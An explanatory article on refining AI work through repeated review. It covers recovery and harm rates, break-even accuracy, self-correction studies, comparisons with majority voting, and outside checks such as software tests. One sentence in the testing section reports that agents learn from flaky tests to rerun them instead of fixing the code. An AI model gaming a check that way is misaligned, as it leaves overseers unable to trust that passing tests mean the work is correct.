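# Refining AI work through repeated review: when it makes the result more correct, and how far to trust it

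## What a refinement loop is and what it is meant to improve

In a refinement loop, a language model writes a draft, one or more reviewers look for defects, and a model revises the draft to address what they report. The reviewers, usually language models too, then check the new version, and the process repeats until a stopping rule ends it. People run such loops on program code, reports, translations, proofs and data analyses, hoping that the last version will contain fewer mistakes than the first. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, class the method as "inference refinement", meaning that the output changes while the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

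### A memo in two rounds

Suppose a town library has kept longer Saturday hours since January, and the council wants a one-page memo on whether this brought in more visitors. The memo must give the recommendation in the opening paragraph and a source for every figure from outside the library. A model writes a draft from the visit counts. In the draft, average Saturday visits rose 25%, from 1,840 last June to 2,208 this June. Library visits across the country grew by 4% over the same year, so the draft attributes the other 21 percentage points to the longer hours. The recommendation to keep the hours comes at the end.

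Three reviewers now read the draft. Each has its own review lens, a single question or point of view that it has to apply.

- With the arithmetic lens, the reviewer reports that 2,208 is 20% more than 1,840, not 25%. It also reports that last June's average is wrong, because the four Saturdays add up to 7,380.
- With the sources lens, the reviewer opens the cited web page and reports that the 4% there refers to e-book loans. Visits grew by 2%.
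- With the clarity lens, the reviewer reports that the recommendation comes too late, and that a council member could not tell what the 4% is a percentage of.

Each of these five reports is a finding, which is a defect that a reviewer says it has found, whether or not the defect is real. A sorting step then adds up the four Saturdays again, gets 7,360, which is four times 1,840, and discards that finding as a false alarm, meaning a report of a defect that doesn't exist. It also merges the two complaints about the 4%, since one edit will fix both. The reviser then changes 25% to 20%, corrects the national figure, briefly explains what that figure measures, and moves the recommendation to the top. This completes one round, which is a review of the current draft and the revision that follows.

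In round two, the sources and clarity reviewers report nothing. The arithmetic reviewer notices that the memo still attributes 21 points to the longer hours, based on the old figures (25 minus 4), when the new figures give 18. The reviser corrects this and the loop stops, because its stopping rule allows at most two rounds, or fewer if there is a clean review, meaning one with no findings. This memo never had a clean review, and no reviewer has looked at the version that goes to the council.

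All three reviewers missed a worse problem, because the draft never mentioned it and no lens covered how the library collected its counts. Over the winter the library replaced the sensor that counts people at its door, and the new one counts small children whom the old one missed. Some of the 18 points come from the new sensor, and nobody knows how many. A review's miss rate is the share of real defects it fails to report. Someone reading the loop's records afterwards can count the false alarms that the sorting step threw out, but not the missed defects, which leave no entry.

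### Who plays the parts

The memo needed a writer, reviewers with their lenses, a step that sorts findings, a reviser and a stopping rule. Commercial tools have most of the same parts. *Code Review*, the documentation for a service from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes several agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) that examine a proposed change to a program at the same time, each looking for a different class of issue. Another step tests their findings against the code's behavior to remove false alarms. The service then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. It doesn't revise or approve the code. The process becomes a loop only when the programmer, or another agent, makes the changes and a new review starts. Each review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

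One model can do every step of a refinement loop. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) tested a method in which the same model answers a question, comments on whether the answer is correct, and then decides on the final answer. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without new evidence or outside feedback.

Another arrangement uses fresh copies of one model. The reviewing copy sees the draft but not the conversation that led to it. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, recommends this, saying that a reviewer with fresh context is "less biased", but offers no measurements. The claim is plausible, since a copy that has never read the writer's justification for a bad step has less reason to accept it. But the copy has had the same training as the writer, so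 it will probably also overlook whatever the writer overlooked for lack of knowledge. A kind of error that several reviewers all overlook is a shared blind spot, and adding more of the same reviewers does not help with it. The third arrangement therefore uses different models to write and review, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

In practice, most loops seem to use the simplest arrangement, a single agent. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined a public catalogue of fifty loops for coding agents and found that 39 used a single agent, nine used one agent to do the work and another to check it, and two had a manager directing helpers. These counts come from one catalogue, classified by one person. The single-agent loops are also less naive than they sound, since half of all the loops in the catalogue relied mainly on a mechanical check, such as a program's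 exit code, rather than on the agent's own view of its work.

### Polish, requirements and correctness

A round of review can change how well the work reads, whether it meets the stated requirements, and whether it is true (or, for a program, whether it works). These are easy to confuse because one list of findings usually covers all three.

Polish covers order, wording, tone and layout. Code can lack polish too. GitHub, the code-hosting company, complains that agents produce "logic that technically works, but nobody would write it that way." Requirements are what the instructions specify, which for the memo were its length, its sources and the place of the recommendation. Correctness is whether what the document says matches the world, and for the memo that depends on whether the longer hours brought in the visitors. The finished memo does well on polish and requirements but overstates its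 main result. A clumsy two-page memo with a sentence about the new sensor would have served the council better.

There is some evidence that refinement loops improve style more than accuracy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs. Refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Adequacy, or how well the translation conveys the original meaning, improved less, and did so less consistently. The refining model moved the text towards its own usual style instead of correcting the draft's errors. Style matters a lot in literary translation, so the proportions may well differ for code or data analysis. Still, Anthropic's documentation addresses the same mix of problems by suggesting that a review open with a tally such as "2 factual, 4 style", so that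 the author knows at once what kind of work is needed.

Polish is easier to see than correctness because it is visible on the page. Anyone who compares the memo's two versions notices within seconds that the recommendation has moved to the top. Checking the requirements takes a few minutes and a copy of the instructions. Catching the wrong percentage requires a calculator, checking the e-book figure requires opening the source, and learning about the sensor requires calling the library. A reader who did all that would hardly need the loop. Most readers don't, and they judge what they haven't checked by what they can see. This can lead to overtrust, which means more confidence in a result than the checks it has passed can justify.

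Experimenters measure the effect of revision by giving models questions with known answers. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Say a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at first. A revision with a 20% recovery rate and a 10% harm rate corrects 6 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 7 of the 70 right ones. The total falls to 69, even though the harm rate is half the recovery rate.

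### Opinions and outside checks

Whatever a model concludes about a draft from reading it counts as an opinion, however confident the wording and however many other models agree. The arithmetic reviewer gave an opinion when it reported that four Saturdays added up to 7,380. The clarity reviewer also gave an opinion when it asked for the recommendation to come earlier, and that opinion was right. An outside check is feedback from something other than a model's opinion, such as a test run, a proof checker, a measurement or a source. The web page with the 2% on it was an outside check, although a model had to read it and might have misread it. Phoning the library to ask how it had collected its counts would have been another, and could have revealed the new sensor.

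Claude Code's /goal command keeps the agent working until a specified condition is met. According to Anthropic's documentation, a separate, smaller model checks the condition after every turn by reading the conversation, but it doesn't run commands or open files. If the condition is that all tests pass, and the agent has run them, the evaluator can base its verdict on the test results in the transcript. If the condition is that a report is accurate, the evaluator might have only the agent's own account of its work, in which case its verdict deserves much less trust, even though the procedure is the same.

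Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for a checker that comes with a guarantee, such as a proof checker, and call a model that scores work without a guarantee a "judge". Macedo ranks a model's judgement fourth among five kinds of verification, below mechanical tests, fixed rules and results from real use, and warns designers not to pretend that it is the first kind. Outside checks also have limits, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong if nobody wrote a test for the case that fails.

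### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The value of a reviewer's opinion depends on how familiar the problem is. A problem is familiar if the model has seen many like it solved and right answers are easy to recognise, as when working out a percentage rise. It is unfamiliar if there are few solved examples or no settled way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. An example is estimating how many people would have visited the library this June under the old hours, since nobody can observe the answer. The memo contained both kinds of problem, and its reviewers did all their useful arithmetic on the familiar one.

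A task can be unfamiliar and still have a checkable result. A theorem that nobody has proved is unfamiliar because there are no solved examples, but a proof checker can still determine whether a proposed formal proof is valid. Choosing which research question deserves a year's work has many precedents, but there is no comparable way to check the choice. Chen and colleagues list research taste, creative writing and dialogue among the tasks that have no checkable signal.

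One way to refine work that depends on taste is to write criteria for it. An engineer at Anthropic set up a generator and an evaluator for two domains, one a matter of subjective taste and the other of verifiable correctness, and first had to develop criteria that turned judgements of taste into something the evaluator could grade. This is sensible, but each round then improves how well the work meets the criteria, and the loop never checks whether the criteria capture good design.

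### From research method to unattended tool

Chen and colleagues trace the cycle of generating, criticising and revising to two 2023 papers, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*. In *Self-Refine*, one model writes, comments on its own output and rewrites it. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. The actor usually keeps one to three pieces of advice in memory. The evaluator's method varies by task. For some household tasks in a text-based simulation, it uses a model's own verdict or a crude rule that flags an agent for repeating itself. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compares the answer with the known right one. *Reflexion*'s results therefore rest on opinions in some tasks and outside checks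 in others, and a reader has to ask which one produced a given gain.

Programmers have since begun running loops unattended. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) dates one popular form to July 2025, when Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line script that repeatedly restarts a coding agent with the same instructions while its progress accumulates in files. Claude Code gained a command for recurring runs in March 2026, OpenAI's Codex gained goals with machine-checkable completion conditions in April, and /goal followed in May. By August, GitHub (2026) had extended its automatic reviewer to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent.

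People seem to talk about autonomous loops more than they openly use them. Lulla and colleagues found such loops in 217 of 36,710 software repositories, though a loop that a programmer starts by hand on a laptop may leave no trace in a repository. They also reviewed practitioners' writing about the loops, which claimed large benefits. One company's system, for example, reportedly produced about 1,300 agent-written changes a week. But these claims came from self-reports and anecdotes, and Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence for them.

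## Whether another round makes the work more correct

### What improves on familiar tasks

Much of the early enthusiasm for refinement loops came from *Self-Refine* (2023). One of its tasks was sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a positive review as a negative one or the reverse. GPT-4's score on this task, which reflects which version judges preferred, rose from 3.8 to 36.2. On school mathematics, where the score counts right answers, the same procedure raised it only from 92.9 to 93.1. A starting score of 92.9% leaves little room to rise, but refinement still removed only about one in 35 of the errors, on balance. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gain of *Self-Refine* across its tasks at 20% and describes its gains in mathematics as modest, even with help from outside signals.

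Literary translation shows the same split within a single task. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, the nine-model study that Chen and colleagues describe, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score the output of four of the models. The reviser was told only to improve the translation. Scores for fluency and for style and terminology rose for all four models. Scores for accuracy, meaning whether the translation kept the sense of the original, fell for all but GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations had been by far the least accurate. GPT-5.2, for instance, gained 6.5 points on style and terminology but lost 1.2 on accuracy.

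Tan and colleagues also tried to find out what the reviser was responding to. When they hid the original text from DeepSeek-V3, so that it could only polish the translation, fluency improved almost as much as before but accuracy fell sharply. They also found that the model's uncertainty about words in its first translation predicted the reviser's changes no better than chance, although one might expect a reviser looking for mistakes to change mostly the words the model had been least sure of. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to concentrate on accuracy raised its accuracy score by a point but made the overall gain somewhat smaller.

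One result, however, suggests that refinement can improve accuracy. Translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first and refined versions side by side and picked the more accurate. In Spanish they picked the refined version for 37 passages and the first for 3, but in German the split was only 14 to 13. Smoother prose may look more faithful than it is, or Spanish may be a favourable case. Either way, accuracy was the least dependable of the gains.

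A review loop can make familiar work more correct when it has better information. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write plans for 480 puzzles, such as working out the order in which to stack blocks. The share of valid plans rose from 81.67% to 90.83% in three rounds. A program built around a plan validator provided the critique by replaying each plan and reporting the step that failed and the condition that step lacked. Liu and colleagues had also trained the reviser on deliberately damaged plans. The loop revised only plans that the validator had rejected, so it could not spoil a valid one. Without the validator or the training, the same base model solved 32.92% of the puzzles by reasoning step by step and 34.79% with Self-Refine.

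### What one revision does to accuracy

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before a revision, so that 1 − *a* is the share that are wrong. The recovery rate applies to the wrong answers and the harm rate to the right ones, which gives

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate

The revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, which happens when

*a* = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

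Revision helps on average below this starting accuracy and hurts above it. To improve, a model that starts at 50% needs to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 90%, the recovery rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate, and at 99%, more than 99 times. In the earlier example, with rates of 20% and 10%, the break-even point was 67%, so a model that started at 70% would lose a little accuracy on average.

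In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Each model revised its own answers once, without new evidence. The tasks were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations). The study covers 82 combinations of model and task because some models lack results on some tasks.

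Results from two of Meta's Llama models show how much initial accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both corrected 35% of their errors. The 8B model started with only 230 right answers out of 1,319. It corrected 381 errors and spoiled 44 right answers (19.1%), so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The 70B model started with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270. It spoiled only 5.4% of them, but that was 159 answers, more than the 122 errors it corrected, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

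The table lists these two with another BoolQ result from Zhang and two tests of Self-Refine by Wan and colleagues. In the Game of 24, a model must combine four numbers to make 24. The two rates determine the values in the break-even column.

| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
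| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 17.3% | 33.3% | 64.7% | 34% | +16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 43% | −32.7 |

GPT-4o changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its overall accuracy still rose substantially. Olmo corrected a smaller share of its errors than the larger Llama did, but its accuracy improved because it kept almost all of its right answers. When a model is already good at a task, preserving right answers matters more than correcting a large share of the wrong ones.

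Some of the measured gains and harms are doubtful. A starting score of 17.4% on GSM8K is suspiciously low. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same problems as an easy control, because models of about this size have little left to gain on them. The 8B model probably had too little room to work out its answers on its first attempt, in which case much of the 25.5-point gain came from having a second try. In Wan and colleagues' tests, a method that reviews answers with a checklist took the model o3-mini from 86.73% to zero on the Game of 24. That looks more like a failure to present answers in the expected form than a failure of arithmetic. When measuring a loop, reading some of the answers marked wrong after review can help show whether the reviewer is at fault.

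In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy in almost half of the 82 combinations: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Results varied widely even on one task. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56% to 84%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 82% to 40%. A loop that works with one model may therefore make another much less accurate, and a published average is a poor guide to how either model will do.

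The wording of the instruction also matters. Zhang had 11 models revise the same initial BoolQ answers under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered accuracy on average, though a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to change the answer led to more corrections, but the number of right answers made wrong rose by more. Telling a reviewer that there must be a mistake is therefore risky when the draft is mostly right.

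Revising only the answers that need it would be better than revising all of them. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict, from the first answer alone, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the classifier blocked the useful revisions and accuracy stayed at 56%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records that every classifier was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

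The formula also works for a report if each statement counts as an answer. Suppose a report contains 200 statements and 190 of them are right. A revision that corrects 35% of the errors will fix three or four. With a harm rate of only 2%, it will also make about as many right statements wrong. Most drafts that people refine are already mostly right, so even occasional careless edits can cancel the benefit of a round.

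To find out whether a review loop makes answers more correct, one can run it on tasks with known answers and count how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right answers it breaks. A hundred tasks will reveal a large drop in accuracy but won't settle a close case. Even with 230 right answers, the statistical range for the 8B Llama's harm rate is 14% to 24%.

### What happens over many rounds

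Suppose both rates stay the same in every round. After one round, the share of right answers is *a* × (1 − harm rate) + (1 − *a*) × recovery rate. If one puts the result back into the same expression again and again, accuracy approaches the level at which corrections and spoiled answers cancel out. This is the break-even accuracy:

limit = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and its limit by 1 − recovery rate − harm rate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the limit is about 65% and each round leaves 46% of the gap. Accuracy would rise from 17.4% to 43% after one round, 55% after two and 60% after three. Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ would fall from 89.3% to 88.2%, 87.5% and 87.1% over three rounds, toward a limit of about 87%. Zhang ran only one revision, so the figures for later rounds are projections.

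The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. If the rates really were constant, a careless draft and an excellent one would end up equally accurate after enough rounds. If the harm rate were also zero, any recovery rate above zero would eventually bring the accuracy to 100%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it over five rounds with eight models and eight sets of questions. In each round, they asked the question again and showed the model its previous answer. The measured accuracy closely followed the predicted curve. Artificially raising or lowering the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. They also found the two rates steady enough from round to round to treat as constants.

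In most loops, the recovery and harm rates probably don't stay constant from round to round, mainly because some errors are easier to correct than others. Say 100 answers are wrong. Half are slips, which a revision corrects 60% of the time, and half are misunderstandings, which it never corrects. The first round corrects 30 of the 100, a recovery rate of 30%. That leaves 20 slips and 50 misunderstandings, so the second round corrects 12 of 70, or 17%, and the third about 5 of 58, or 8%. The rate falls even though the model hasn't changed, because fewer of the remaining errors are slips. The harm rate can fall for a similar reason, since the least stable right answers tend to be lost in the early rounds.

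When both rates fall, the loop settles before it reaches the predicted limit. Bilal and colleagues could observe this directly because they used the same instruction in every round and set their models to always give the most probable output. Under those conditions, once a revision reproduces its input exactly, every later revision will too. This happened at the first revision for 49% of the solutions, and changes to the final answer became rare after four revisions. Another round of the same kind won't change a solution that has settled, whether it is right or wrong.

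*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that, in tests of up to five passes on a question-answering benchmark, a model revising its own answers gained almost nothing after the first pass. Adding answers from a second model didn't produce lasting gains either, although the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

The translation study partly tests whether the starting draft stops mattering. Tan and colleagues had a strong and a weak model each revise translations by both. When the strong model revised, the quality scores almost converged. After three rounds, its own drafts scored 89.8 and the weak model's drafts 88.3. When the weak model revised, the gap persisted. The strong model's drafts had fallen from 85.7 to 75.5, but the weak model's drafts had reached only 66.1. Starting with a good draft therefore still helped after three rounds, even when a weaker reviser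 was making it worse. The comparison with the formula is loose because these are quality scores rather than shares of right answers.

The planning loop, by contrast, repaired about a fifth of the remaining invalid plans in each round, with no sign of a decline. Of its 480 plans, 88 were invalid at the start. The loop repaired 17 of those in the first round, 15 of the remaining 71 in the second and 12 of the remaining 56 in the third. A plausible reason is that the validator supplied new information in every round by identifying what was wrong with the latest version of the plan. A model that rereads its own work has no comparable source of new information.

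The constant-rate curves of Yang and colleagues probably fit so well partly because constant and falling rates both produce a curve that changes quickly and then flattens, and the two are hard to tell apart over only five rounds. Their models also drew answers partly at random, so an answer that survived one round could still change in the next. The formula is useful for estimating the effect of the first round or two, but it doesn't justify running twenty.

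Unlike a fixed set of questions, a long document can gain new statements with each revision, and some of these will be wrong. The next round then starts with errors that no earlier review could have found.

### The negative verdict of 2024 and what has changed

In 2024, the evidence on intrinsic self-correction looked discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that asking a model to reconsider its reasoning, without telling it whether its answer was right, often made the answer worse. It also found that the gains reported in earlier papers frequently came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop, as summarised in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026).

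If the experimenter ends the loop as soon as the answer is right, no right answer is ever revised. This makes the harm rate in the formula zero, so accuracy can't fall. On a yes-or-no question, learning that the first answer was wrong also reveals the right one. Someone using a loop on real work isn't told whether the answer is right.

Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found that reported gains often depended on conditions that rarely hold in practice, such as access to reliable outside feedback, and that some comparisons were unfair. Developers seem to have accepted this, since Chen and colleagues report that almost every new refinement system in their 2026 survey takes its critique from an outside signal and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

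Newer models have produced more encouraging results, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with a single revision and no outside feedback. Revision improved the average score on every benchmark when results from all five models were pooled.

The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a long formula. Such a set is hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula clause by clause. Haiku's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini's rose from 97% to 100%.

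On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Haiku's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision. Revision corrected wrong answers on 11% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 8.5%. Since only 11% had been right to begin with, the model abandoned about three quarters of its right answers. It was mostly exchanging one guess for another. A user who saw only the net result would think revision had helped slightly, and would not know that the model could not recognise its own right answers.

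Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily answers can be checked in each part of a reasoning benchmark. Revision tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). They chose their tasks partly because self-correction seemed to have a chance of working on them, so the overall improvement shouldn't be taken as typical. They also didn't test long reports or code, which many people want to refine.

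Another round can still make the work worse when the task is easy to check. Checking a solution to the Game of 24 takes a few seconds of arithmetic, yet DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, turned 45% of its correct solutions into wrong ones when Wan and colleagues applied Self-Refine to it. With their own method, which first has the model restate the problem and its constraints in general terms, the same model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.7%. The way the revision is set up can evidently matter as much as the task.

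Reasoning models may also have less to gain, because they already check and correct themselves while working out the first answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models gain less because their errors are "deeper" and hard to correct, while weaker models make shallow errors that are easy to fix. This fits the small gain Stav and colleagues saw for Gemini on general reasoning, from 80.9% to 82.3%. It's still a hypothesis, and a model that starts with a high score will show small gains even if its errors are no deeper than other models'.

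Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Zhang describes two such methods from 2025. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, to improve correction over several turns. S²R rewards a model for checking its work as well as for getting the final answer right. The model in *ReForm* (2025) translates mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements that a computer can process. After reinforcement learning, it used two rounds on 25.7% of tasks, up from 12.0%, and sometimes used four or five, which never appeared in its earlier training examples.

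A model that revises more often is not necessarily better at revising, so these counts alone don't show much. But they do limit how widely the 2024 conclusion applies. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction in models that had been trained to answer questions. Their conclusion still holds as a default for an untested loop, but it is probably too pessimistic for a model that has been trained to correct itself and is working on a task where it can readily check its own answers.

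### Revising or starting again

A review loop uses more computation than a single answer, and there are simpler ways to use extra computation to improve accuracy. The simplest is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency or majority voting. It works when right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time, even if all the wrong attempts give the same answer. Voting is more accurate still if the wrong answers differ.

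A loop should therefore be compared with voting that uses the same number of model calls. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, one for the draft and two for each round. If the result is compared with a single answer, any improvement could come from using seven times as many calls rather than from the review itself.

Mirzaei ran a fairer comparison on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He measured how much text each of seven methods generated, including critiques the user never sees, and compared each method with voting that generated the same amount. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten of them the method did reliably worse, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. Even with the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion with compulsory retries scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

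To isolate the model's judgement, Mirzaei drew eight answers to each question, then either had the model pick the best or took the most common one. For the smallest model, taking the most common answer was better by 8.0 points on one set of problems and 11.3 on the other. For the largest, the advantage shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Choosing among answers seems to become harmless as models improve. Rewriting them still made results worse at every size he tested, though none of the models was anywhere near the current frontier.

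The planning puzzles give the same ranking. When Liu and colleagues allowed each method three outputs, Self-Refine solved 34.79% and voting solved 45.83%.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) seemed to find the opposite, but the paper acknowledges that it did not compare methods using equal compute. Its method drew eight solutions to each problem, refined each one four times and then took a vote. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 58.0%, against 29.4% for a plain vote over eight solutions. Each refinement took three calls to the model, so the refined version made 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote made eight.

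Two months later, much the same team ran that comparison in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*. Bilal and colleagues combined the two approaches. They revised each solution only until it stopped changing, then used the remaining computation to start a new one. At equal computation, the combination tied with plain voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Revision improved individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, and it used computation that could otherwise have produced about six times as many votes.

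On one graphics processor, the combination needed a median of 78.5 seconds per problem, while voting took 176.5 seconds to reach the same accuracy. Starting fresh solutions also worked better than continuing to revise the old ones (84.6% against 81.5%). So if a loop has stopped changing its draft and there is still money to spend, it is better spent on a new draft from a fresh conversation.

*Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for revision. Its method uses a small separate network, trained to track the model's confidence word by word as it works through a problem, to decide whether to accept the answer, have the model recheck it or have it try a different approach. With an average of about 2.7 refinement steps, the method matched or beat a vote over 512 attempts while generating about 190 times less text. But a vote over 512 attempts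 is an inefficient baseline, since far fewer attempts usually give most of the benefit of voting. The network was also trained on mathematics problems with known answers, and one of its three options, trying a different approach, is close to starting again rather than revising.

Fresh attempts do so well because they are made without seeing the earlier draft. A reviser reads the draft first, so the draft's mistakes influence the new version. A fresh attempt may make mistakes too, but it has no particular reason to repeat the draft's mistakes unless they reflect something the model generally gets wrong. In that case voting also fails. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, a vote over five attempts lowers the chance to 32%.

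Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Five numbers are easy to tally, but even two good memos will differ in almost every sentence. One can still compare the parts of a memo that have definite answers. For the library memo, that would mean asking several fresh copies to calculate the percentage rise from the raw counts, and looking into any disagreement before revising the text. This would have caught the incorrect 25% figure, but it would not have revealed the new sensor, because every copy would have started from the same counts.

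## Giving the loop a check outside the model

### Listing what could show that the result is wrong

A phone call could have revealed the library's new sensor, but somebody has to think of such a check, preferably before the loop starts. One way to find these checks is to write down what you would expect to see if each claim that readers will act on were false, and where you could look without asking a model.

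Checking the visit counts and the cited page will catch a mistake in the memo's 20% or 2%, but its main claim, that the longer Saturday hours brought in the extra visitors, needs another check. Weekday hours stayed the same, so the weekday counts may show whether there was another cause. A jump in Tuesday visits over the winter would suggest that something besides the Saturday hours had changed, and a phone call could establish what. This comparison takes a few minutes and uses figures the library already has.

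Some claims on the list will have no outside check. They will rest on a model's opinion however many rounds the loop runs, and it helps to know in advance which ones they are.

When several checks are possible, the best is usually the one with the lowest false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong results that the check accepts. The table ranks the common kinds of check roughly by this rate, with the most reliable first.

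| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or solver | The proof is valid, or the solution satisfies the written constraints | A formal statement that differs from the real problem |
| Running the program | How it behaves on the inputs tried | All other inputs |
| Comparison with an older system | Both give the same output on the same input | Errors that both systems contain |
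| Recalculation | The figures follow from the data | Bad data, or the wrong formula |
| Primary source | The source supports the claim | Errors in the source, or a misreading of it |
| Rubric applied by a model | The work appears to meet written criteria | Whatever the model overlooks |

The ranking holds only if the check addresses the right question. A proof checker is more rigorous than a phone call, but it would not have found the sensor.

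*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes proof checkers, which accept no invalid proofs, from program tests and model judges, which accept some wrong answers. Mathematicians can therefore accept a model's machine-checked proof of an open problem without trusting the model, provided they have read the formal statement and agree that it expresses the problem.

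Recalculation is a weaker check than it looks when the calculation involves chance. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of doing economic theory with AI agents, warns that a simulation run with only one random seed (the number that determines its random draws) can confirm a false claim. Its own simulations had this weakness, though repeating them with other seeds would take little work.

A model's judgment against a rubric is still only an opinion, but it can be useful. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports internal tests in which a separate grader with a rubric raised success at generating structured files by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Adding more graders may not help much. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least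 six of eight model judges.

### Three kinds of software test

Programmers have more outside checks to choose from than most people, and Osmani recommends three.

An end-to-end test operates the whole system as a user would. For an online shop, it might put an item in the cart, check out and wait for the confirmation page. Osmani would choose this kind of test first, because unit tests, which each cover one small piece of code, can all pass while the feature is broken. A failed end-to-end test can also give the reviser more information. A unit test might report only a timeout after 30 seconds, while an end-to-end test can supply a screenshot in which the order button is disabled because the payment form never loaded.

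The shop test would miss a fault that appears only when a customer enters a discount code. It would also miss a wrong charge if it checked only for the confirmation page. End-to-end tests also tend to be slow and flaky, which means they sometimes fail even though the code works. Osmani warns that an agent learns from flaky tests to run the test again instead of fixing the code.

A property test checks a rule that should hold for every input by having a program generate thousands of inputs to try to break it. For example, encoding text and then decoding it should return the original text. The generated inputs may include an emoji or a stray quotation mark that a programmer typing examples by hand would not have thought of. But the test covers only the stated rule, so an encoder that was meant to compress the text but leaves it unchanged would pass every time.

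A differential test runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and compares the results. If a company rewrites its payroll program, it can feed last year's records to both versions and investigate every payslip that differs. Osmani suggests using random inputs or a sample of real ones, and keeping a list of intended changes so that the test doesn't report them as faults. If the old program always miscalculated overtime and the new one copies the mistake, the test will find no difference.

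All three depend on the inputs. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), an agent that searches for inputs that reveal errors found one that exposed a faulty program, even though the program had passed a benchmark's entire test suite.

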